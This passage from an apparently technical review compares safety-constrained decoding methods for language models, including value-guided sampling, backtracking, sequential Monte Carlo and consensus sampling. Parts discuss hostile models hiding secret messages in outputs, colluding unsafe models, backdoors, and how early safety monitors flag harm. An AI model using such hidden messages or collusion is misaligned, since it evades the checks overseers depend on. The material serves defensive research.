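Rohatgi and colleagues trained value estimators for several small tasks. On the three-token example, backtracking stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary value-guided sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

In a more realistic task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write valid tests for a Python function. Both methods used the true verdict at the last step, so every test they returned was valid. Backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, a difference of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of object the tests used and in the number of distinct tests.

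The same model also wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Ordinary masking can force such a sentence into an awkward ending. For the backtracking version, Rohatgi and colleagues assumed that the chance of success shrinks by a fixed factor with each remaining token, rather than using a trained estimator. GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting sentences more coherent than the masked ones for a wide range of values of that factor.

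To save time, the implementation stops at the first finished text it reaches, a shortcut the main theorem doesn't cover. In the two-step example with uninformative estimates, this would make 2.9 percent of outputs start with *a* instead of 1 percent, which is still far better than 50 percent. However, these tasks involve short outputs and mechanical checks, and none tests a veto on harmful text.

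*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the method to continuous data and confirms that accuracy improves with more running time. In a two-dimensional test with an inaccurate verifier, the distance to the target fell from 2.78 to 1.07 as samples per run rose from 512 to 32,768. With an exact verifier, the distance was 1.00.

### Steering leads to unfamiliar text

When an estimator is trained on the base model's responses, prefixes appear in its training data about as often as the base model writes them. A filter changes those proportions. If the filter removes half of the base model's probability at each of 20 steps, the remaining prefixes are about a million times as common in filtered text as in the training data, which may contain no similar examples.

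Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, because each extra draw is another chance to pick a token that the estimator overrates. Suppose nearly every continuation of some prefix is harmful, and the estimator wrongly passes 2 percent of the candidate tokens. A bad token then gets through 2 percent of the time with one draw, but 55 percent of the time with up to 40 draws if the errors are independent. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) cites this kind of over-optimistic selection as a reason not to simply follow a verifier's highest scores.

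This may have caused some of the failures that Einbinder and colleagues published. When a user asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the unfiltered and filtered models both called this harmful. The unfiltered model then offered "knowledge for personal growth" and warned about the damage. The filtered model offered "insights on understanding and preventing" manipulation, which sounds safer, but then listed the tactics. One example isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the sampling was unlucky, since a prefix correctly valued at 0.9 still ends badly one time in ten.

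Einbinder and colleagues report no separate accuracy figures for filtered text, so the size of this effect is unknown. Calculating the look-ahead exactly under a simpler model does not avoid the effect. The hidden Markov model that Weng and colleagues use was trained on the base model's unsteered text, and it may imitate the base model poorly after unusual prefixes. One possible remedy is to have the steered system write prefixes and the base model finish them, then train the estimator on the verdicts. The training data would then contain the kind of prefixes that steering produces, while still reflecting how the base model would continue them.

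### How early is harm predictable?

Einbinder and colleagues tested their estimator separately on each quarter of a response. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses it flagged using each quarter's average score and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Dataset | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70 | 75 | 78 | 69 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 78 | 78 | 78 | 76 |
| BeaverTails | 53 | 71 | 66 | 59 |

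The figures hardly rise towards the end, so harm does not seem to become steadily more visible, probably because responses to these prompts mostly comply or refuse early. But the estimator misses 24 to 41 percent of unsafe responses even in the last quarter, when little of the response remains to predict. Some of its errors must therefore come from failing to recognise harm rather than failing to foresee it.

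Monitors that check a response as the model writes it also flag many responses early. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* caught about half of harmful responses within the first 10 percent of their tokens and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks a response sentence by sentence, gave its first unsafe verdict after an average of 5 to 27 percent of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

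Averages like these can leave out the failures. *TRACE* (2026) describes a safety monitor and shares only its name with Weng and colleagues' method. It defines the detection position only for responses that the monitor detects. By that definition, a monitor that catches 60 percent of harmful responses at the 10 percent mark and misses the other 40 percent has an average detection position of 10 percent.

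An alarm can also come early in a response without predicting the failure. If a response gives dangerous instructions in its first sentence, an alarm at the 10 percent mark comes after the harm has begun. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* to timing measures that report only how much of the response a monitor reads. They propose marking the token where a failure starts and separately counting the alarms that come before it.

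In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models to detect when a model would repeat itself until it reached its token limit. They set each threshold so that at most 5 percent of healthy validation responses raised an alarm. For Apertus and Llama, most first alarms came before the repetition started, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. For Mistral, most came after it had started.

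The usual accuracy measure did not reflect such differences. On Apertus, classifiers reading different layers of the network all separated failing from healthy responses almost perfectly, but the share of tokens they flagged in the 256 positions before the repetition varied sevenfold. A classifier for harmful text could likewise score well on complete responses but give a token-level veto little warning. Harmful text also varies much more than repetition does, so the lead times may not apply to it.

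### What a decoder can do at a dead end

When every candidate fails the filter, the decoder can continue with the least bad token, stop, or go back to an earlier token. At a true dead end, continuing means giving up the veto, because the guard would reject every possible ending.

Some apparent dead ends are not real. At the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues' system had to use the least bad token in 68 percent of responses, yet 96 percent of responses were harmless. In most of these cases, safe endings still existed, but the threshold was probably higher than any available token could reach. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 80 left the rate at about 70 percent, so a shortage of candidates was not the main cause. Using the least bad token keeps the text going, but it also means picking the highest of many noisy estimates. If 40 tokens have the same true value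 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen token's estimate is about 0.22 too high on average.

Stopping preserves the veto if the system withholds the draft and returns a fixed message that the guard accepts. If the user has already seen part of the draft, as with SentGuard, stopping only limits the harm. SentGuard saved between 64 and 451 tokens per response on average by stopping early. Stopping also leaves a request unanswered whenever the filter raises a false alarm. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes the same trade-off in checking chains of reasoning: rejecting a correct beginning can produce a needless "I don't know", and accepting a faulty one can produce a wrong answer.

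Going back preserves the veto if an exact checker approves the finished text before anyone sees it. Restarting from scratch is the simplest method, but the texts that pass still appear in the sampler's distorted proportions. Rohatgi and colleagues' walk also corrects the proportions if it runs long enough. Both methods have to withhold the text until it is finished, because the system cannot take back a token that the user has already read. If a prompt has no acceptable response, neither method can succeed, so the decoder needs to stop after a set number of attempts.

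## Can weighted drafts correct token-level choices?

Backtracking repairs a draft by deleting tokens. A system can instead write several drafts, leave them unedited, and correct the probability of choosing each one. This correction uses the per-step normalisers, which the token-level sampler already computes and then discards.

### Weighting complete drafts

Apart from the constant Z, an output's sequence-level probability is its token-level probability times its per-step normalisers. The system can therefore write several complete drafts with the token-level product, weight each draft by the product of its normalisers, and pick one at random in proportion to these weights. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the weights importance weights.

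In the two-step example, a draft that starts with *a* has normalisers of 0.5 and 0.0198, which multiply to a weight of 0.0099. A draft that starts with *b* has normalisers of 0.5 and 1, so its weight is 0.5, about 50 times as much. Half of all drafts start with *a*, but they account for only 1.9 percent of the total weight. Half of those end harmfully, so harmful drafts account for just under 1 percent of the weight, which matches the sequence-level rate.

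This result is exact only with unlimited drafts. With fewer, the rate of harm lies between those of the two products.

| Number of drafts | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.97% |

With two drafts, nearly all the remaining harm comes from pairs in which both drafts start with *a*. Their weights are tiny but equal, and the choice depends only on the drafts' relative weights.

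The same thing can happen to a larger batch if the token-level product makes the bad beginning much more likely. Suppose both models start with *a* 90 percent of the time. The token-level product then starts with *a* 98.8 percent of the time, and in 88 percent of batches all ten drafts do. The sequence-level product would start with *b* 38 percent of the time, but choosing among ten weighted drafts gives *b* only about 10 percent of the time. When all ten drafts start with *a*, nothing in the batch reveals the problem, because a perfect sampler would also produce ten equal weights.

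The number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence of the target from the drafts' distribution, as Loula and colleagues note. In the original two-step example, this divergence is 0.6 nats, so a handful of drafts is enough. A text with ten independent choices of the same kind has ten times the divergence and needs roughly 400 drafts. Weighting also moves the drafts towards the sequence-level product whether or not that product is safer. In the variant with 100 safe endings after *b*, the sequence-level product is the more harmful of the two, so weighting the drafts would increase the harm.

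### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights while the drafts are unfinished. The system writes several drafts, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it adds a token to every draft and multiplies the draft's weight by that step's normaliser. It then draws a new set of the same size from the current drafts in proportion to their weights, so a draft with a high weight can be copied several times, while one with a low weight usually disappears. The new drafts start again with equal weights, and copies of the same draft soon differ because the system samples their next tokens separately.

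Suppose eight of ten drafts start with *a* and two with *b*. After the second step, the eight have a combined weight of 0.08 and the two have a combined weight of 1. When the system refills the ten places, copies of the two *b* drafts take more than nine of them on average. If the text contains ten such choices and the system refills its places after each one, each choice ends harmfully about 1.3 percent of the time. With ten drafts, the system handles each choice as well as it handled the single one. If it weighted drafts only at the end, it would need hundreds of them to do the same.

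The drawback of refilling is that it discards drafts at random. Even when all ten weights are equal, any particular draft has a 35 percent chance of getting no place in the next round. Loula and colleagues therefore refill only when the weights have become very unequal, which they measure by the effective sample size. A typical threshold is a third of the number of drafts. In the example with eight weak drafts and two strong ones, the effective sample size is 2.3 out of 10, which is low enough to trigger refilling.

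After many rounds, all the drafts may descend from a single early one. For example, one of ten drafts of the web service that returns files to visitors might use a fixed list of permitted files, while the other nine join the visitor's file name to a folder. If the weights don't yet distinguish the two designs, the safer one may disappear by chance. If the surviving drafts all leave out the path check, the system can only choose among faulty programs. Sequential Monte Carlo only moves forward, so it can't return to the choice of design, as a sampler that backtracks could by deleting text.

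As the number of drafts grows, such losses become rarer and the method converges on the target. The speed of convergence depends on the rule used to choose tokens. Dang and colleagues consider grammar masking a weak rule for this purpose because it does not account for how likely each token is to lead to a valid text.

### Cheap checks and costly checks

Loula and colleagues built a system that combines a base model with any number of checks, each of which scores a text at zero or higher. The target probability of a complete text is the base model's probability multiplied by all of the text's scores, then rescaled once so that the probabilities of all complete texts sum to one.

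The system runs fast checks, such as a grammar check, on every token in the vocabulary to help choose each token. It runs slower checks, such as a simulation, only on the drafts, and multiplies each draft's weight by the ratio of its new score to its previous one. The system doesn't have to compare drafts after every token. When it writes Python, for example, it waits until every draft has another complete line.

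Loula and colleagues tested this on four tasks with ten drafts each:

- In goal inference, Llama 3.1 8B had to state the goal of a block-stacking plan in a formal planning language. The costly check simulated the plan and compared the outcome with the stated goal.
- In the molecule task, the same model wrote drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, and a chemistry program checked the unfinished ones.
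- In data science, Llama 3 70B wrote Python. The costly check ran the unfinished program on a test case and looked for runtime errors.
- In the database task, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote queries, and the costly check tested whether each column belonged to the table it was supposed to come from.

The table separates the parts of the method. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy, except in the molecule task, where they measure average drug-likeness. "Refilling" means replacing weak drafts with copies of strong ones. The data science task had no grammar mask because the model already reliably wrote grammatical Python.

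| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Mask | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Mask, weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| Mask, weights, refilling | 40.1 | 20.5 | – | 59.6 |
| Mask, costly check | 28.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.1 |
| Mask, costly check, weights | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| All of these, with refilling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

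The weights, which correct for token-level rescaling, contributed least. They added about four points on database queries, with or without the slower check, and made no significant difference to goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort the output less in these tasks than in ordinary prose. The slower checks and refilling brought much larger gains, except on database queries, where refilling changed nothing. On three of the four tasks, five drafts with refilling did at least as well as 50 drafts weighted only at the end. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

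Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the target, using one problem per task. Drafts without weights were the furthest from it on all four tasks. For molecules, however, refilling raised the score by 17 points without significantly changing how close the method came to the target. Better approximation may therefore not fully explain the gains, although one problem per task is weak evidence either way.

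All of these checks can find faults in unfinished text. The Python check finds programs that crash, but the web service without a path check does not crash when a visitor asks for an ordinary file. A test could reveal the defect by asking for a file outside the public folder, but only after the model has written the line that opens the file, so the faulty drafts keep their full weight until then.

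### Learned look-ahead inside the sampler

One way to lower a draft's weight earlier is to estimate its final score before it is finished. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a network to make these estimates, which they called twist functions. The ideal twist for a prefix is the average final score over the base model's continuations. If the score is a checker's verdict of 1 or 0, this average is the value of the prefix.

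In the simplest version, the base model writes the drafts without steering, and the system multiplies each draft's weight by the ratio of its new twist to its old one. In the two-step example with exact values, a draft that starts with *a* has a twist of 0.01 and one that starts with *b* has a twist of 1. The system can replace the drafts that start with *a* before it writes any endings, whereas it could detect the problem from the normalisers only one step later. At the last step, the real verdict replaces the twist.

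Because of that last step, errors in the twists don't change the target. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the sampler's estimate of Z is right on average even if the twists are poor. But with a limited number of drafts, a twist that is too low can still remove a good draft early, and later weights cannot bring it back. Zhao and colleagues chose their training method partly to avoid this. It raises the twists for the beginnings of texts that fit the target and lowers them for beginnings that the current twists make too common.

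In the hardest test, a story model with 33 million parameters had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. This reverses the usual goal, but a developer might do it to find rare failures. Finding one such story by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and weighting complete drafts from the base model generally found none. Refilling the pool of drafts according to the learned twists eventually gave samples close to the target. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well required orders of magnitude fewer drafts, and refilling then made no difference. The same reasoning applies to a veto when acceptable outputs are as rare as toxic stories were here.

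The number of drafts still needed depends on the training method and the task. In a milder version of the toxicity test, the divergence of the target from single drafts written with the twists was 1.07 nats when the twists were trained by Zhao and colleagues' method and 2.00 nats when they were trained by FUDGE's. By the exponential rule, correction would take about three drafts with the first method and about seven with the second. In another test, the same story model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given 10-token continuation. The divergences were 8.9 nats for Zhao and colleagues' method and 19.9 for FUDGE's, which correspond to roughly 7,000 and 400 million drafts.

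### Storing what earlier drafts revealed

A system that answers the same prompt repeatedly can also learn from its earlier drafts. Park, Wang and colleagues did this for grammar masks in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). Their method, ASAp, starts with an estimated value of 1 for every prefix that the grammar permits, which is equivalent to using the ordinary mask. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and updates the estimate for the prefix at each position. The new estimate is the sum of the base model's probabilities for the permitted next tokens, each multiplied by the stored estimate for that token.

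Park and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a binary string that ends in 1, under a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The language model Mixtral ended its strings in 1 about 90 percent of the time without the grammar, but only 30 percent of the time with masking. In their illustration, the model has a one in 100 million chance of stopping after the fifth 0. Once ASAp has sampled 00000, its estimate for starting with 0 drops from 1 to less than one in a billion, and later samples almost never start that way.

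The first sample gets no benefit from this. Untried prefixes keep an estimate of 1, so the estimates are never too low, but they become exact only with unlimited samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding (2024)* points out that the method must discover each error before it can avoid it. This makes it about as slow as discarding whole drafts when there are many errors, and the number of errors to discover grows exponentially with length.

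Özgü and colleagues recently compared ASAp with plain masking and their own method, SHIM. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking. Their averages also imply that its output was about twice as far from the target as masking's, probably because ASAp favours untried paths after a limited number of samples. SHIM trains a small classifier in advance on 1,000 completions from the base model, each labelled valid or invalid. The classifier uses the grammar checker's state to estimate the probability of a valid ending, so it is a future discriminator for grammars. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

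Stored estimates do little to prevent harms in free text. ASAp stores estimates for exact prefixes after one prompt, so if one early word in a dangerous cleaning guide changes, ASAp treats the guide as a new path with an estimate of 1.

### Rejecting tokens without checking them all

Computing a normaliser exactly means running the check on every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this by checking only the tokens it draws. If a token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest until one passes. The accepted token follows exactly the same distribution as with a full mask.

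The system still needs the normaliser for the draft's weight, so it continues drawing until a second token passes, which may be the same one again. It then estimates the normaliser as

(1 − r) / (n + 1)

where r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose the base model gives one forbidden token a probability of 0.9 and one permitted token 0.1, so that the true normaliser is 0.1. The estimate is then 1 in 1 percent of cases, 0.5 in 9 percent and 0.05 in 90 percent. These average exactly 0.1, so the weights remain valid, although they are noisier than exact ones.

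Lipkin and colleagues illustrate a low normaliser with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A sentence about the cost of a home loan can satisfy the rule up to "30-yr fixed mortg". The model then assigns almost all its probability to finishing the word, which would break the rule. The normaliser falls close to zero, and the sampler replaces the draft with another.

The system usually had to check only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, this made it about 50 times as fast as full masking, with the same accuracy. The next table compares a single draft checked at every token, ten complete drafts from the base model with the failures discarded, and five weighted drafts with refilling. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the seconds per example.

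| Task | One checked draft | Ten drafts, failures discarded | Five weighted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 56.9 (1.1 s) | 60.0 (2.8 s) | 60.8 (5.3 s) |
| JSON | 78.1 (3.8 s) | 84.5 (6.2 s) | 90.3 (10.5 s) |
| Goal inference | 18.0 (0.8 s) | 20.5 (4.6 s) | 52.8 (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 56.8 (0.6 s) | 53.9 (2.0 s) | 56.8 (1.5 s) |
| Pattern matching | 99.3 (0.1 s) | 78.1 (0.3 s) | 99.0 (0.4 s) |

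Five weighted drafts did better than a single checked draft on the first three tasks but took three to five times as much computation. On the last two tasks, the check rules out every token that has no valid continuation, and weighting did not improve results. On database queries, discarding failed drafts was almost as accurate as weighting and took half the time.

A safety classifier that is too slow to score a whole vocabulary could probably score two or three tokens per step. But the method requires a check that rejects a token only if no acceptable text can follow it, and a harm classifier can't be guaranteed to do that. If it rejected the opening "Pour bleach onto an acidic descaler and", it would also block the warning that might have followed, and weighting the drafts couldn't restore it.

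### When every draft is harmful

Choosing in proportion to weight always returns one of the drafts. If one draft in 100 is harmless, about 90 percent of batches of ten independent drafts contain only harmful ones. A guard with a soft veto gives every draft in such a batch a positive weight, so the system returns a harmful text however small those weights are. Even when a batch includes a harmless draft, a soft veto leaves some chance of choosing a harmful one.

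The chosen draft therefore has to pass a final check that judges it independently of the rest of the batch. If the checker's verdict is part of the weight, a batch in which every draft fails has a total weight of zero, so the program can't choose a draft and has to reject the whole batch. If it went back to the last weights that were above zero, it would override the veto and choose a draft that had failed the check.

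Refilling makes the probability of such batches higher than the figure for independent drafts, because ten drafts that share a beginning tend to fail together. A new attempt should start from the prompt instead of a surviving prefix.

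## What does a veto on the complete output guarantee, and at what cost?

A veto on the complete output acts only once the text is finished, so it doesn't have to predict where a prefix leads. Its guarantees can therefore cover harms that can't be detected from any single token. The drawback is that the system discards drafts and sometimes gives no answer.

### Rejecting finished drafts

In the simplest version, the base model writes complete drafts until one passes a checker, and the program releases that draft. The released draft is an exact sample from the target distribution, which value-guided decoding only approximates.

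If a share v of drafts passes, the program must generate 1/v drafts on average. In the two-step example, 50.5 percent of the base model's outputs are safe, so a program with an exact checker needs about two drafts on average. If only one draft in 100 is acceptable, the program needs 100 on average, but 37 percent of the time the first 100 all fail. A 99 percent chance of getting an acceptable draft requires about 460 drafts.

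The program needs a limit on the number of drafts because there may be no acceptable response, and because checkers make mistakes. Suppose 99 percent of the base model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and the checker passes every harmless draft but also 2 percent of the harmful ones. Each draft then has a 1.98 percent chance of being harmful and passing, and a 1 percent chance of being harmless and passing. If the program continues until a draft passes, 66 percent of the released texts are harmful. If it stops after three drafts, it releases a harmful text for 5.8 percent of requests and refuses 91 percent of them. With a limit of R drafts, the chance of releasing a harmful text is at most R times the chance with a single checked draft.

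*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or image so well that no checker can detect it by inspecting the output. Long programs can hide security flaws in a similar way. But the model that hid the message gives its own output a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing its probabilities with a second model's can expose an output that looks harmless.

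### A bound without a definition of harm

The sequence-level product uses those probabilities, and its risk has a limit that applies to every kind of harm at once. Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and let p(U) and g(U) be the probabilities that the base model and the guard write something in U. If the exponents are α and 1 − α, the product's risk S(U) satisfies

S(U) ≤ p(U)^α × g(U)^(1 − α) / Z

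The right-hand side is the weighted geometric mean of the two risks, divided by the normaliser. We can prove the inequality by dividing each model's probabilities for the outputs in U by that model's total risk, so that they add up to one within U. Factoring p(U)^α × g(U)^(1 − α) out of the sum over U then leaves a sum of weighted geometric means of the rescaled probabilities. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and these arithmetic means add up to one, so the remaining sum is at most one. This is Hölder's inequality, and it extends to any number of models whose exponents sum to one.

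In the two-step example, the base model's risk is 0.495 and the guard's is 0.005. With exponents of one half, their geometric mean is 0.0497. Dividing this by the normaliser, 0.5995, gives a bound of 8.3 percent. The actual risk equals the bound because U contains only one output. The token-level product has a risk of 25 percent, three times the bound.

The bound applies even if nobody knows exactly what U contains. If the guard rarely writes insecure programs, the bound limits the probability of insecure programs, including those with flaws that no one has discovered. But the guard's low risk helps only if Z is not too small. A developer can also reduce the risk by giving the guard more weight. With an exponent of 0.9 for the guard and 0.1 for the base model, the risk in the example falls to 0.96 percent, but the output then resembles the guard's much more closely.

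Taking the minimum of the two probabilities instead of their product gives a stronger bound, the lower of the two risks divided by the normaliser Z. In the example, the minimum is 0.005 for each output that begins with *a* and 0.5 for the one that begins with *b*, so Z is 0.51 and the risk is 0.98 percent. Chan and colleagues show that, of all combined distributions, the minimum has the smallest worst-case ratio of its probability for an output to any member's probability for the same output.

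### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for any number of models, first published in November 2025 and since revised. It requires k models that can generate outputs and compute the probability of any given output. The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds, but doesn't have to specify which models are safe.

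In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and has it write a complete draft. It then computes the draft's probability under all k models and accepts the draft with probability

average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

If it accepts no draft in R rounds, it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

In the two-step example with s = 1, the base model and the guard assign the harmful output probabilities of 0.495 and 0.005. The smaller probability is 0.005 and the average is 0.25, so the algorithm accepts such a draft 2 percent of the time. The safe output that begins with *a* has the same two probabilities in reverse and the same acceptance rate. Both models assign the output that begins with *b* a probability of 0.5, so the algorithm always accepts it. Overall, the algorithm accepts a draft in 51 percent of rounds.

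| Rounds (R) | Abstains | Harmful output | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.95% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.98% | 5.0% |

The risk of producing an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the maximum number of rounds. In one round, the probability of drafting and accepting a particular output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This average can't exceed the output's average probability under the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of those models, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the other models.

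The probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance of acceptance in a single round. Dividing the safest models' average risk by Z gives a second limit on the risk, which does not depend on R. This is why the risk in the table levels off at 0.98 percent while the guaranteed limit keeps growing with R.

The guarantee depends on choosing s correctly. With s = 2 in this example, the acceptance probability is always 1, so the algorithm returns its first draft, which comes from a randomly chosen model and is harmful 25 percent of the time. With s = 1, one safe model is enough to limit the risk, but one hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain by assigning negligible probability to everything the other models generate.

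If more than half of the models are safe and their distributions overlap, hostile models can no longer force the method to abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output and adding these up. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound falls to 1 percent after 44 rounds, but the risk of an unsafe output can then be up to 44 times that of the safe models, so those models have to be very safe. They also have to fail in different ways from the unsafe ones. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against hidden backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreak prompts work on many models.

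Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for given models and a given s, no sampler that abstains as rarely as theirs can have a lower worst-case ratio between its risk and that of the s safest models.

### Hidden messages

The number of rounds, R, also limits how much secret information a hostile model can pass on through a response. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm is equivalent to one in which the safe models write all R drafts and the hostile models can influence only which draft the algorithm returns, or whether it abstains. These R + 1 outcomes can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2 bits per response with three rounds. Sending a 67-bit number would then take at least 34 responses, so the limit gives little protection against a model that answers thousands of requests.

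Kalai and colleagues tested this with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 images that contained one. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none in 30 attempts at any setting. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four.

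The experiment is a demonstration rather than a demanding test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their distributions overlapped perfectly. The hostile source gave all its probability to its own image, which made that image easy to reject. Z is exactly one half here, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent, and the results match these within the margin of error. With only 30 prompts, finding zero hidden messages is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent, although the theory implies a far lower one.

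A second experiment used random 64-bit strings, again with two safe sources and one that hid a message. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance. The unsafe source always included its message, whereas a random string contains a one-bit message half the time and a 16-bit message about once in 65,000 strings.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. If a user asks for a dangerous program in ten harmless parts, each response can be outside the unsafe set even though the assembled program is in it. Kalai and colleagues exclude harms that arise over several interactions, as well as harms to society that do not come from any single output, such as unequal treatment of different groups. If every model gives a harmful response to a prompt, the algorithm does too.

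### Answering instead of abstaining

A successor method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes it as the same algorithm with a different final step. When all R rounds fail, it selects up to s rejected drafts with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the draft with the largest total probability across the models, excluding the s models that assign that draft the lowest probabilities.

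This adds a term to the bound on risk, equal to the probability of rejecting every draft, (1 − Z)^R, times the probability that the draft chosen afterwards is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but when Z is small it may account for nearly all of the risk. The term matters even in the two-step example. The algorithm always accepts *b*, so if it rejects five drafts, they must all begin with *a*. If it breaks ties at random, it then returns a harmful draft half of the time, which raises the overall risk from 0.95 to 2.4 percent.

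The paper reports that the new method is about five times as safe, but it measures safety by the share of requests that receive a response written by a safe model, so abstaining counts as a failure. The next table separates the outcomes and gives each as a percentage of requests. The last column is calculated by subtraction. Unsafe models are a minority in the first two rows, and they coordinate to manipulate the result in the last two.

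| Setting and method | Safe model's response | No response | Unsafe model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| Minority, reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Collusion, consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Collusion, reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

In both settings, the new method returned about twice as many responses from unsafe models as consensus sampling did, but a larger share of its responses came from safe models. Under collusion, 91 percent of consensus sampling's few responses came from unsafe models, compared with 32 percent for the new method. Which method is better depends on how much worse a harmful response is than no response. The experiment simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the safe models' probabilities, and it recorded which model produced each response rather than whether the response was harmful.

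If someone later judges a response harmful, an optional feedback step excludes the model that gave that response the highest probability, at least for similar requests. In about 90 percent of cases, the excluded model was unsafe. But this step requires someone to recognise the harm, which is impossible for the hidden messages that motivated consensus sampling.

### Overlap shrinks with length

All of these bounds divide by Z or lead to frequent abstention when Z is small, and Z tends to shrink as texts get longer. In a product with exponents of one half, the overlap at one step is the sum, over all tokens, of the square root of the two models' multiplied probabilities. Suppose this overlap is 0.9 at every step, whatever came before. The models don't have to disagree much for that. If one gives two words probabilities of 72 and 28 percent and the other reverses them, the overlap is about 0.9.

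Because the steps are independent, the overlap over the complete text is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of tokens. A program can draw from the product by rejection sampling. It picks one of the two models at random to write a draft, then accepts the draft with a probability equal to the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for it divided by their arithmetic mean. The acceptance rate is exactly Z.

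| Tokens | Overlap | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | about 38,000 |
| 200 | 0.0000000007 | about 1.4 billion |

At 200 tokens, the overlap Z is about 7 in 10 billion. Weighted drafts with refilling could reduce the computation, but they would not change Z in the risk bound. If a guard writes an insecure program once in a thousand attempts and the base model does so half the time, the geometric mean of their risks is about 2 percent. Dividing that by Z gives a number far above one, so the bound does not rule out any level of risk.

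The assumption of independent steps is pessimistic because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a good language model adapts to the text so far. If two models prefer different punctuation but both continue in the style already in the text, they disagree at the first opportunity and agree afterwards. Closely related models also lose overlap more slowly. With an overlap of 0.99 per step, 13 percent remains after 200 tokens. Still, Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap between current language models as a crucial limitation, citing experiments in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped little.

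They suggest several ways to increase overlap. Short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, leave less room for different wordings. For longer texts, several large models could each give a short hint to a small, trusted model. The small model would write the response, and the large models would only decide whether it is valid. Another option is to multiply every acceptance probability by a constant, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the guaranteed limit on risk by the same constant.

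### Copyright as a test case

Among harms that depend on the whole output, researchers have developed these guarantees furthest for copying protected text. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) starts from the rule, used in the United States and many other countries, that a plaintiff claiming copyright infringement must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. A model trained without the work had no access to it, so any resemblance in its output is accidental.

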